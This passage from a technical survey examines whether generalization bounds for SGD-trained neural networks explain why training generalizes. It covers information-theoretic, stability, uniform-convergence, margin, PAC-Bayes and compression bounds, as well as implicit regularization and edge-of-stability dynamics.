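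The circularity doesn't arise during the first pass through the data, when V_t is a true variance. Neu and colleagues acknowledge that V_t's meaning is much less clear over several passes.

Wang and Mao avoid the circularity by using zero as the comparison vector. Steps at an interpolating solution then add nothing to their bound, which makes sense because the weights have stopped moving. The formula of Neu and colleagues still adds η_t²‖ḡ‖²/σ_t² for each of these steps, although neither the network nor its generalization gap is changing.

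But when the variance is defined without unseen data, a low value late in training no longer indicates good generalization. When Wang and Mao trained networks on partly random labels, the variance first fell, then rose as memorization began, and then fell again while the networks continued to overfit. Their bound can still hold because it sums the variance over the whole training path, but it does not explain why that sum should be small on natural data.

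### What it costs to remove the measured quantities

Another way to complete the argument is to replace the path quantities with constants known before training. Neu and colleagues do this for a single pass with a μ-smooth loss, the case behind the rates in the previous section. If the variance of a single-example gradient is at most v at all weights, and the batch size b, the learning rate η and the noise level σ stay constant, the theorem gives, up to a constant factor,

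$$|\text{gap}| \lesssim R\mu\,\eta T\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac{R\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{vT}{bn}}+\mu dT\sigma^2$$

There is nothing left to measure, but the bound now shrinks only for limited amounts of training:

| Steps T | Batch size | Learning rate η | Product ηT | Bound as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | constant | 1/√n | √n | does not shrink |
| n | constant | 1/n | constant | n^(−1/3) |
| √n | √n | 1/√n | constant | n^(−1/2) |

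In the classic setting (first row), ηT grows like √n, which cancels the √n in the denominator of the first term. That term doesn't contain σ, so no choice of virtual noise can reduce it.

In the second row, the first term shrinks like n^(−1/2), but the other two are of order 1/(nσ) and nσ². These two balance when σ is of order n^(−2/3), which makes both of order n^(−1/3). (The paper prints n^(−4/3) for σ, but this must be the value of σ² to give the n^(−1/3) rate.) In the third row, the best σ is of order n^(−1/2), and all three terms shrink like n^(−1/2).

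The bound shrinks only in the two settings where ηT stays constant. If every gradient has norm at most G, SGD can move the weights by at most ηTG in total. So the bound improves with more data only if SGD does not use that data to move the weights much further.

For a network of realistic size, the bound permits very little training. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, and with a loss between 0 and 1, R = 1/2. With the constants from the theorem, the first term is Rμ·ηT·√(2d/n), or about 4.1μηT, which is below 1 only if ηT is less than about 0.25/μ. A standard safe learning rate for gradient descent on a μ-smooth loss is 1/μ, so all of training could total no more than a quarter of one such step. A network that has barely moved from its starting point has a small gap only because it has learned almost nothing.

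The worst-case constants also contain little information about the data. They must hold for all weights, including those that SGD never visits, so they may be no smaller for true labels than for random ones.

### How the bound can become a tautology

The virtual noise can be as large as we like, which creates a different problem. The proof starts by splitting the gap of the real weights W exactly into the gap of the noisy weights W̃ and the changes in loss that the noise causes. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, point out that a split like this can be uninformative.

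If we replace W̃ with a fixed vector, such as all zeros, it contains no information about the training set. Its expected training loss therefore equals its population loss, and the two cancel. The right-hand side is then the population loss of W minus its training loss, which is the same gap that appears on the left. Haghifam and colleagues show that Gaussian noise has the same effect if the weights must stay in a bounded region and the noise grows without limit.

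The theorem of Neu and colleagues can collapse in the same way. Its penalty is the absolute value of a difference, and by the decomposition it equals |gap(W) − gap(W̃)|. Suppose that the gradients have bounded length and the number of steps is fixed. As the noise grows, V_t and Γ_t stay bounded while the σ_t² that divides them increases, so the square root tends to zero. The gap of W̃ also tends to zero, because W̃ retains almost no information about the training set. The penalty therefore tends to |gap(W)|, and the theorem becomes

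$$|\text{gap}(W)|\le|\text{gap}(W)|$$

This bound is perfectly tight for every data set, including one with random labels, but it doesn't explain generalization. So even if the lowest value over all noise schedules is close to the true gap, this is not evidence that low variance and flatness cause good generalization, because the penalty may already contain the gap.

Haghifam and colleagues avoid the tautology by taking the absolute value of each change in loss separately. In the earlier example, where noise raised the training loss by 0.30 and the population loss by 0.25, this increases the penalty from 0.05 to at least 0.55. The change penalizes large noise, but it also penalizes a sharp solution at which noise raises both losses equally. Haghifam and colleagues also prove that, for some convex problems on which gradient descent generalizes well, this stricter bound stays large at every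 noise level. Wang and Mao's closed form isn't a tautology either, because under its assumptions the penalty keeps growing with the noise.

### What a conditional theorem is good for

These objections don't make the theorem false, and a conditional theorem can be useful without explaining why its conditions hold. For example, it can cover several methods with one analysis. Neu and colleagues include momentum by redefining the weights and the update, and Partohaghighi recovers the earlier fixed-noise bounds as special cases.

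A bound can also suggest new training methods. Wang and Mao designed one to reduce the sensitivity of the loss to noise by training on an equal mixture of the loss at the current weights and the average loss at several noisy copies of them. With ten copies, the test accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, was 75.09% on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), compared with 72.16% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it was 94.45%, compared with 93.68%. Wang and Mao took the figures for ordinary training from another paper. The gains suggest that reducing sensitivity can help, but not that plain SGD generalizes because it already reduces sensitivity without the added term.

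A third use is to certify a particular network. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, split the training set into five parts and train a network without each part in turn. They then classify the images in the missing part by a vote among their nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound on the test error adds three error rates, each with a margin for chance:

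- how often the vote gives the wrong label
- how often the vote disagrees with the network that produced the layer
- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data

For ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the bound came within 8.0 percentage points of the test error. This is far tighter than most bounds for networks trained in the ordinary way, but it depends on how well the hidden layer separates the classes. Göring and colleagues write that the bound measures this separation but "does not create it". They deliberately avoid analyzing the optimizer so that the bound applies to SGD and other optimizers alike.

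Such a certificate resembles a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training to estimate the population loss. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) argue that a validation set measures performance after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. They say a meaningful bound should predict how algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions and help people design new ones. The classical bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does this for small models, because we can calculate it before training.

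By this standard, the path-dependent bound of Neu and colleagues is closer to a measurement than to a prediction, since we must train networks before we can evaluate it. It is also a poor measurement, because estimating the population gradient would require held-out images, and 10,000 of those are enough to calculate a network's error rate directly to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The version with worst-case constants makes predictions before training, but only for networks that have hardly been trained. For a bound to predict the generalization gap after realistic training, we would need to use the data, the architecture and the learning rate to derive the variance and sensitivity along the training path.

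## Do the other main theories leave the same step unexplained?

Four other families of theory bound the generalization gap: algorithmic stability, uniform convergence over the solutions SGD selects, norm and margin bounds, and PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. Most of them also lack a useful dynamical claim. In one well-known example, however, we know exactly what training does, but the bounding claim fails.

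### Algorithmic stability

A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a strict version called uniform stability. A method A is ε-uniformly stable if, for all data sets S and S′ that differ in one example,

$$\sup_z \mathbb E_A\left[\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

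where ℓ is the loss on a single example z, and the average covers only the method's own random choices. The expected gap is then at most ε. To see why, swap one training example for a fresh one and retrain. The new network has never seen the removed example, so its expected loss there equals the population loss. The original network's expected loss on the same example equals the training loss, and the two differ by at most ε.

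For convex losses, the bound takes only a few lines to prove. The proof assumes that the loss on every example is convex and μ-smooth, with gradients of norm at most L. It compares two runs of SGD with batch size 1, one on S and one on S′, that use the same starting weights and the same random order, and tracks the distance between their weight vectors.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that S and S′ share. If the learning rate η is at most 2/μ, a gradient step on a convex loss never moves two points apart, so the distance does not grow.
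- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

Each step therefore adds at most 2ηL/n on average. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2LηT/n, and the loss changes by at most L times the distance:

$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{2L^2\eta T}{n}$$

With L = 1, η = 0.01 and one pass through the data (T = n), the bound is 0.02, regardless of how many weights the model has. Fifty passes raise it to 1. With a learning rate of order 1/√n, the bound after one pass is also of order 1/√n, whereas the bound of Neu and colleagues does not shrink as n grows in this setting.

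Nobody has to measure anything along the training path here, because the proof derives stability from the update rule. For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues also bound the training loss. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the weights that fit the training set best, then for a suitable learning rate the average of the weights along the path has an expected population loss of at most

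$$\mathbb E\left[\min_w L(w,S)\right]+DL\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{nT}}$$

The labels affect the bound through D. If a linear model has enough weights to fit random labels exactly, its minimum training loss on them is zero. But its population loss can't be lower than that of guessing, so D must grow at least as fast as √n. D may be much smaller on true labels, but the theorem takes D as given.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and a gradient step can then multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ημ. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage by noting that SGD meets the differing example within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. The two runs usually stay identical for a long time, and if the learning rate falls at least as fast as c/t, it is already small when they separate. For losses between 0 and 1, this gives

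$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{1+1/(\mu c)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{\mu c+1}}\,T^{\frac{\mu c}{\mu c+1}}$$

When μc is large, this bound is close to T/n, the number of passes through the data. With 50,000 examples, L = c = 1 and μ = 100, the bound is 0.91 after one pass and about 87 after a hundred. They could not prove any reasonable form of stability for full-batch gradient descent on non-convex losses, because every step uses every example and the two runs separate immediately.

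The non-convex bound also fails the random-label test. Uniform stability covers all data sets, and the constants L and μ must hold for all weights and labels, so the bound differs between true and random labels only because random labels need somewhat longer training. Hardt and colleagues call their bounds pessimistic, since the distance between two trained networks grew more slowly than linearly in experiments where the theory allows exponential growth. They also offer no guidance on how to make training both stable and accurate. Stability theory therefore makes a claim about training dynamics, but the claim is too weak to explain why neural networks generalize.

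### Uniform convergence over the solutions that SGD selects

The random-label experiment rules out a useful uniform convergence bound over every network an architecture can express. It does not rule out a bound over the much smaller set of networks that SGD returns on natural data. However, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, built a linear example in which uniform convergence fails even when the bound covers only the solutions SGD returns.

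Each input has two parts. The signal part x₁ has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part x₂ has D coordinates, each Gaussian with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ starts at zero and takes one gradient step per training example to increase y·h(x), with learning rate 1. Whatever the batch size, it ends at

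$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_2^{(i)}$$

The classifier is right whenever y·h(x) is positive. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the typical values are:

| Input | Signal's contribution | Noise's contribution | y·h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise part negated | 4 | −32 | about −28 |

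The test error is about 0.004%. But if we negate the noise in every training example, the classifier gets the whole altered set wrong.

The altered set S′ is exactly as likely a training set as the original S, because the noise is symmetric. A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the absolute difference between population error and training error for every classifier in the set, on every typical training set. The definition lets us discard a small share of training sets as untypical, but we must discard the same ones for every classifier. If we discard at most a quarter, at least half of all training sets remain along with their altered versions. For any such pair, the bound must hold on S′ for the classifier trained on S. That classifier has an error of 1 on S′ and, like every classifier in the set, a population error near 0, so the bound is at least about 1.

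Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it with SGD to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and its test error fell roughly as n^(−1/2). When they moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that the decision boundaries SGD finds generalize because they are simple on a large scale, but have many microscopic fluctuations around the training points.

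In the linear example, we have a formula for the final weights, so we understand the dynamics. But knowing that SGD returns a solution in this set doesn't let us conclude that the generalization gap is small.

Several replies defend uniform convergence. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply it to a surrogate Q, a predictor that behaves much like the trained one but depends less on the data:

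$$\text{gap}(W)=\text{gap}(Q)+\left[\text{population loss of }W-\text{that of }Q\right]+\left[\text{training loss of }Q-\text{that of }W\right]$$

The identity is stated in expectation. In one of their examples, a classifier of binary strings errs only on the exact opposites of its training points. The surrogate redraws the first few bits of each training point at random. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, redrawing somewhat more than 13 bits is about what their result requires for uniform convergence to work for the surrogate. Negrea and colleagues warn that a poor choice of the surrogate Q makes the identity a tautology. If Q does not depend on the data, or equals the trained predictor, the gap appears on both sides.

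Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) object in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that, with the altered data set, the predictor has low test error and high training error, which is little reason for concern. The argument does not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the population loss exceeds the training loss. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but reply that existing techniques are in effect two-sided, and they extend their negative result to PAC-Bayes bounds. Zhou and colleagues then studied a noisy regression problem with a few useful features and a very large number of junk ones. Two-sided bounds fail there too, but uniform convergence succeeds if we consider only predictors that both interpolate the data and have a small norm, though neither restriction is enough alone.

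Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. Let v be the mean squared length of the inputs, after setting aside a few strong directions. Up to small corrections, every interpolating weight vector of norm at most B has a population loss of at most B²v/n. They also derive how small the norm can be. If w* is the true weight vector, the label noise has variance σ² and the remaining directions are numerous enough, some interpolating solution has a norm of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/v) or less. Substituting this for B gives

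$$\text{population loss}\lesssim\left(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac vn}\right)^2$$

For example, with ‖w*‖ = 1, σ² = 0.5, v = 100 and 10,000 examples, the norm is about 8 and the bound on the error is 0.65, while the lowest error any predictor can achieve is 0.5. With a million examples, the norm rises to about 72 but the bound falls to 0.51. Gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest-norm solution in linear models, so this argument includes both a bound on the error and a reason gradient descent finds a solution the bound covers.

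### Norm and margin bounds

For deep networks, theorists have proved bounds of a similar form but have not derived the norm. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the margin of an example, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

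$$\text{error rate}\le\text{share of training examples with margin}\le\gamma\;+\;\widetilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R_A}{\gamma n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The Õ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the network's width. ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, so ‖X‖/n shrinks like n^(−1/2). The spectral complexity R_A of a network with weight matrices A₁, …, A_K is

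$$R_A=\rho_1s_1\,\rho_2s_2\cdots\rho_Ks_K\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{d_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right]^{3/2}$$

Here s_i is the spectral norm of A_i, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and ρ_i limits how much the layer's nonlinearity can increase the distance between two inputs. The product therefore limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. The distance d_i is the sum of the lengths of the rows of A_i − M_i, where M_i is a reference matrix chosen before training, often zero.

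This bound can change with the labels. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by plain SGD without regularization, once with true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar. After division by R_A‖X‖/n, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, which is consistent with a larger bound for those labels.

But the theorem holds for all weights, however they were found, and its proof doesn't involve SGD. Bartlett and colleagues conclude from measurements of trained networks that SGD selects predictors whose complexity scales with the difficulty of the task. An explanation of how training produces such predictors would have to derive R_A and the margins from the photographs, the architecture and the learning rate.

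The observation may also fail when the amount of data changes. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST with batch size 1 until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, where n is the number of training examples, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one grew at least as fast as n^0.68, while the test error fell as n^(−0.43). At these rates, the bounds rise at least 43-fold between 128 and 32,768 examples, while the test error falls 11-fold. Larger batches reduced this mismatch, so the result depends on training settings that the theorem does not include.

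### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network whose weights we draw at random from a distribution Q. Fix another distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for losses between 0 and 1, every Q satisfies

$$\text{gap}(Q)\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where KL is relative entropy. A flat solution helps, because Q can then spread widely around it without raising the training loss, and a wide Q can lie closer to P.

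Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks by searching near weights found by SGD. Their networks classified MNIST images, with the ten digits merged into two classes. They centred P near the random starting weights, started Q at the trained weights, and adjusted Q's mean and variances by gradient descent on the bound. The resulting error bounds were between 16% and 22%, compared with actual errors of about 3%. For random labels, the bound was above 100%. However, these bounds apply to the randomized and re-optimized network, not the one that SGD returned.

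Compression bounds replace the distribution with a short description. If a code fixed before training can describe the network in C nats, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the union bound over all N networks with C in place of ln N, so a network that compresses well counts as simple even if it has millions of weights. As with mutual information, C can be at most 1,000 nats if the bound is to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 on 50,000 images. For the small Inception network, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per weight.

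By 2026, the bounds for some image classifiers were much tighter. For example, Göring and colleagues' bound came within 8.0 percentage points of the test error on CIFAR-10. Early bounds for language models treated each whole document as an independent example. These models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so the bounds required compressing them more than 100-fold, which severely degraded their performance.

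Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, work with single tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model predicts. They keep the preceding text fixed and ask how well the model would predict a freshly drawn next token. For a model with N weights of b bits each, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the complexity per token is C ≈ (N/D)·b·ln 2, and

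$$\text{expected loss}\le\text{training loss}+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{loss from rounding}$$

Σ reflects how much the loss varies between tokens. The √(2C) term accounts for the loss added by mixing the predictions with a little uniform guessing, which keeps the loss bounded. The last term is the rise in loss from rounding the weights to b bits.

Finzi and colleagues estimate that the added terms come to about 1.8 nats for a model with 3-bit weights, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and 20 training tokens per weight, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, compared with a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing. This means the model does at least as well as choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000. They also evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints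 and training data, and found that the bound improved with model size.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with the number of active features in a dictionary of about 16,000 to 25,000. Its bounds, in bits, are looser:

| Model | Calibration size | Empirical loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
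| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

For comparison, the 3.8 nats of Finzi and colleagues are about 5.5 bits, although the two works bound different quantities.

Another approach keeps the weights fixed and bounds the generalization gap only for the choice of prompt, as in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025). A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 216 nats to describe. With 1,000 examples, the simple compression bound still allows a gap of about 0.33, so the paper uses priors that favour likely prompts.

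### Why did training find a compressible solution?

The language-model bound of Finzi and colleagues is non-vacuous largely because the models are small relative to their data. At 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a model can store 0.15 bits per training token, while recording one random token from the vocabulary takes 15.6 bits. No optimizer could make such a model memorize random text, so the puzzle of the random-label experiment does not arise. A theory still needs to explain how training reaches a low loss with so little storage, and why the trained weights tolerate rounding.

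Finzi and colleagues use the loss curve to limit how much information a trained model can contain. For each training token, they take the model's loss just before it trained on that token and subtract the final model's loss. The sum over all tokens is an approximate upper limit on the information in the final model. In the Pythia models, this sum grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the limit per training token falls as models and data grow together. But the calculation starts from a measured loss curve, and they say that it "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". They attribute the model's tolerance to rounding its weights to the rapid decay of the Hessian's eigenvalues, but they don't explain that decay.

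A tight certificate shows that an overparameterized image classifier has not memorized random labels, because a network that has memorized them has no short description and its compression bound is vacuous. The true labels follow a pattern, so a network that fits them can have a much shorter description, but some networks that fit them don't compress. For example, we could train a large enough network on the 50,000 photographs together with 50,000 further images that carry random labels. It would classify every photograph correctly while also storing all the random labels. We could use a certificate to distinguish this network from one trained on the photographs alone, but only after both have finished training. To explain why ordinary training ends at a compressible network, we would have to analyse the updates themselves.

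## What makes gradient variance and sharpness fall during training?

Sharpness usually rises early in neural network training, and theorists still lack a good explanation for this. They have had more success explaining what stops the rise and why large learning rates and small batches lead to flatter solutions. Most of their results hold only near a minimum or for small steps. Most also concern gradient variance on the training set, whereas the bound of Neu and colleagues contains the population-centred variance.

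### Finite steps act like a penalty on large gradients

With an infinitely small learning rate, gradient descent would follow gradient flow, a smooth path that always moves in the direction of steepest descent. A finite step keeps its initial direction even though the gradient changes along the way, so it drifts off this path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the steps stay closer to the gradient flow of a slightly different loss than to that of the original loss.

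To derive this loss, write g and H for the gradient and Hessian of the training loss L at the current weights w. Following gradient flow for a time η leads to

$$w-\eta g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg+O(\eta^3)$$

but a gradient step leads to w − ηg. The flow would land in the same place, up to order η³, if we added −(η/2)Hg to its velocity. Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², this amounts to gradient flow on the modified loss

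$$\widetilde L_{\text{GD}}(w)=L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

For example, if a single weight w has loss hw²/2 and ηh = 0.2, one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified loss.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the argument to SGD. Suppose that one pass through the data uses each of m = n/b batches once, in random order, and that batch k has gradient g_k and Hessian H_k at the starting weights. Each step shifts the weights at which later batches compute their gradients. Averaged over all orders, the pass ends at

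$$w-m\eta g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{j\neq k}H_j\,g_k+O(m^3\eta^3)$$

Gradient flow for the same total time mη gives the same expression, except that its sum also includes the terms with j = k. SGD lacks these terms because it never recomputes a batch's gradient partway through that batch's own step. Their absence has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\widetilde L_{\text{SGD}}(w)=L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|g_k(w)\|^2$$

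If we also average over the ways of dividing the examples into batches, this becomes

$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2+\frac{n-b}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4b}\,\widehat V(w)$$

where V̂ is the empirical gradient variance. With small batches the last term dominates, and its strength depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. So this is a dynamical claim of the kind that the generalization bounds lack: SGD drifts towards weights at which the training examples have similar gradients.

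Smith and colleagues tested whether the penalty matters by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at a very small learning rate, 2⁻⁹, and adding the penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised test accuracy. The best strength for the explicit penalty was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without it. In another experiment, they took several gradient steps on each batch before moving to the next. The theory predicts a penalty proportional to the length of each step, and the steps have to be shorter with this method for training to remain stable. With the best step length for each method, test accuracy was 93.5% for ordinary SGD and 88.8% with 16 steps per batch, even though taking 16 steps per batch meant 16 times as many updates.

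But the derivation requires mη to be small. With 50,000 images and batches of 32, one pass takes about 1,560 steps, so at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶, mη is about 24. Smith and colleagues call their assumption an extreme approximation and say that higher-order terms may matter in practice. The result also describes the average over many orderings of the batches, not the path of a single run.

The penalty is also limited because it disappears at interpolation, where every batch gradient is zero. All interpolating solutions therefore have the same modified loss, whether or not they generalize. The penalty can influence which of them training reaches, but it can't move the weights from one to another afterwards. In some models, it doesn't even affect which solution training reaches. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) notes that for least squares, gradient descent and SGD may take different paths from zero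 to the same minimum-norm solution.

### Training-set variance and the variance in the bound

Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, reached a similar penalty by asking how much one step widens the generalization gap. Suppose the current weights don't depend on the training set. A full-batch step lowers the training loss by about η‖∇L‖² and the population loss by about η∇L·ḡ, where ḡ is the gradient of the population loss. Averaged over training sets, the difference is

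$$\text{increase in the gap}\approx\frac{\eta\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}$$

Here Σ is the covariance of single-example gradients under the data distribution, so tr Σ is their population variance. Roberts then compared two full-batch steps with two steps on separate halves of the data. On average, the half-batch steps behave as if the loss contained an extra term equal to a quarter of this increase. SGD therefore drifts towards weights where the next step would widen the gap less.

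This ties the penalty to generalization only while training examples still resemble fresh ones. Roberts points out that the training and test gradients diverge quickly as a model overfits, and that the difference between their averages then also contributes to the generalization gap. The variance V_t in the bound of Neu and colleagues has two parts, the squared length of this difference and batch noise. The penalty of Smith and colleagues acts only on the batch noise.

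In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) tried to connect the two kinds of variance. In statistics, the bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary across new data sets by resampling the existing data. They propose that differences between batch gradients similarly indicate how much the gradient would vary with new data, and that SGD avoids weights where these differences are large.

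They illustrated this on loss surfaces with only two weights. The population consisted of 30 functions, all with a minimum at the point (7, 7). Each also had a minimum or maximum at one of eight other points, chosen at random. A training set was an average of 30 draws from these functions, with repeats allowed, so it could contain a deep minimum that the population did not share. In one such set, the false minimum at (7, 1) was deeper and broader than the true one, but SGD still settled at (7, 7), where the gradients of the different functions varied less. Over 100 starting points, SGD had an average test loss of 5.33, while full-batch gradient descent and a version of it with added Gaussian noise that didn't depend on the data had losses of about 11 and 14. So to match SGD, the noise had to reflect how gradients differed between examples.

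Their theory begins with an approximation of the expected gap as half the trace of H·A. The matrix A measures how far the final weights move when one training example is replaced. The approximation requires this movement to be small. It also requires small gradients at the end of training; the stated assumption covers only the average training gradient, but the proof uses the gradient on each example. For M passes with small learning rates and batches of one example, they then show that, up to error terms,

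$$\operatorname{tr}(HA)\le M\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\operatorname{tr}\!\left(H\left[\Sigma(W_t)+(g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^{\top}\right]\right)$$

where g_t is the gradient used in step t and ḡ is the population gradient at W_t.

The main theorem of Lan and colleagues shows that, as the number of training examples goes to infinity, the covariance of the training gradients, summed over the path, converges to the sum of Σ. They conclude that the implicit penalty reduces the Σ part of the bound. They write that the remaining part is "neither estimated nor regularized by SGD". Apart from the weighting by H, that part is the population-centred variance V_t for batches of one example. In this account, therefore, nothing controls the quantity that must be small for the bound of Neu and colleagues to be small.

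The theorem about Σ also has little relevance to interpolating networks. Its proof requires the training covariance to approach Σ uniformly over a bounded region of weights, which happens when the data set grows and the model stays fixed. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels is far from this limit, since its gradients nearly vanish on the training images but not on new ones.

Lan and colleagues also tested explicit penalties for both parts of their bound. In a regression problem with 40 examples and 100 features, of which only five mattered, a penalty on the empirical variance improved on plain SGD. Adding the second penalty at twice the strength reduced the best test loss by a further 14%. For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images, the second penalty alone lowered the test loss at moderate strengths, but strong penalties could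 raise it at larger learning rates.

These tests don't show that anything controls V_t, because both penalties use the average training gradient in place of the population gradient. With batches of one example, the second penalty is a random estimate of the first. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Lan and colleagues dropped the average gradient to save computation, which left the squared length of the batch gradient, the penalty Smith and colleagues had already derived for ordinary SGD. The improvement suggests that strengthening this penalty can help.

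### Which minima can SGD stay at?

Another explanation for low sharpness is that SGD cannot remain at some minima. Consider a model with one weight and two training examples, and two minima at which both examples have zero loss. Near a minimum, the loss on example i is about a_i x²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and a_i is the curvature for that example. A step on this example multiplies x by 1 − ηa_i. With a learning rate of 0.8, the two minima compare as follows:

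| Curvatures on the two examples | Average curvature | Full-batch descent multiplies x by | SGD multiplies x², on average, by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 2 | −0.6 | 2.92 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

Full-batch gradient descent uses only the average curvature, so it converges to either minimum if it starts close enough. At the minimum with curvatures 0 and 4, half the steps of SGD with single-example batches leave x unchanged and the other half multiply it by −2.2, so SGD can never get closer. On average, each step multiplies x² by (1 + 4.84)/2 = 2.92. At the other minimum, every step multiplies x by −0.6, so SGD converges.

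In general, let h be the average curvature and s² its variance across examples. If SGD draws batches of b examples with replacement, the mean square of x does not grow as long as

$$h+\frac{s^2}{b\,h}\le\frac2\eta$$

With curvatures 0 and 4, the left side is 2 + 2/b and the right side is 2.5, so SGD returns to the minimum only if batches contain more than four examples. Large learning rates and small batches thus rule out minima that are sharp or where the curvature differs greatly between examples. Sharpness alone doesn't measure this difference, since both minima in the table have an average curvature of 2.

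Wu and colleagues studied this kind of stability in 2018, and others later found exact thresholds for SGD on quadratic losses. Stability rules out some minima but doesn't determine which of the others SGD will reach. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds that the stability of minima doesn't explain any regularizing effect along the path to them. The stability condition is also weak for networks trained with cross-entropy, because the curvature of this loss goes to zero as the network becomes more confident in the training labels. A network that fits random labels confidently enough can therefore also meet the condition.

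### Training at the edge of stability

Learning rates affect sharpness long before training approaches a minimum. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges if λ exceeds 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) shows a typical run in which a vision transformer, an image classifier, trains by full-batch gradient descent on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. Its sharpness rises to 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the training loss goes up. But instead of diverging, the network moves to a region of lower sharpness, the oscillations shrink, and the sharpness starts rising again. It stays near 200 for the rest of training while the loss falls over the long run.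 Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

A loss with two weights reproduces the basic cycle:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,x^2-\varepsilon y$$

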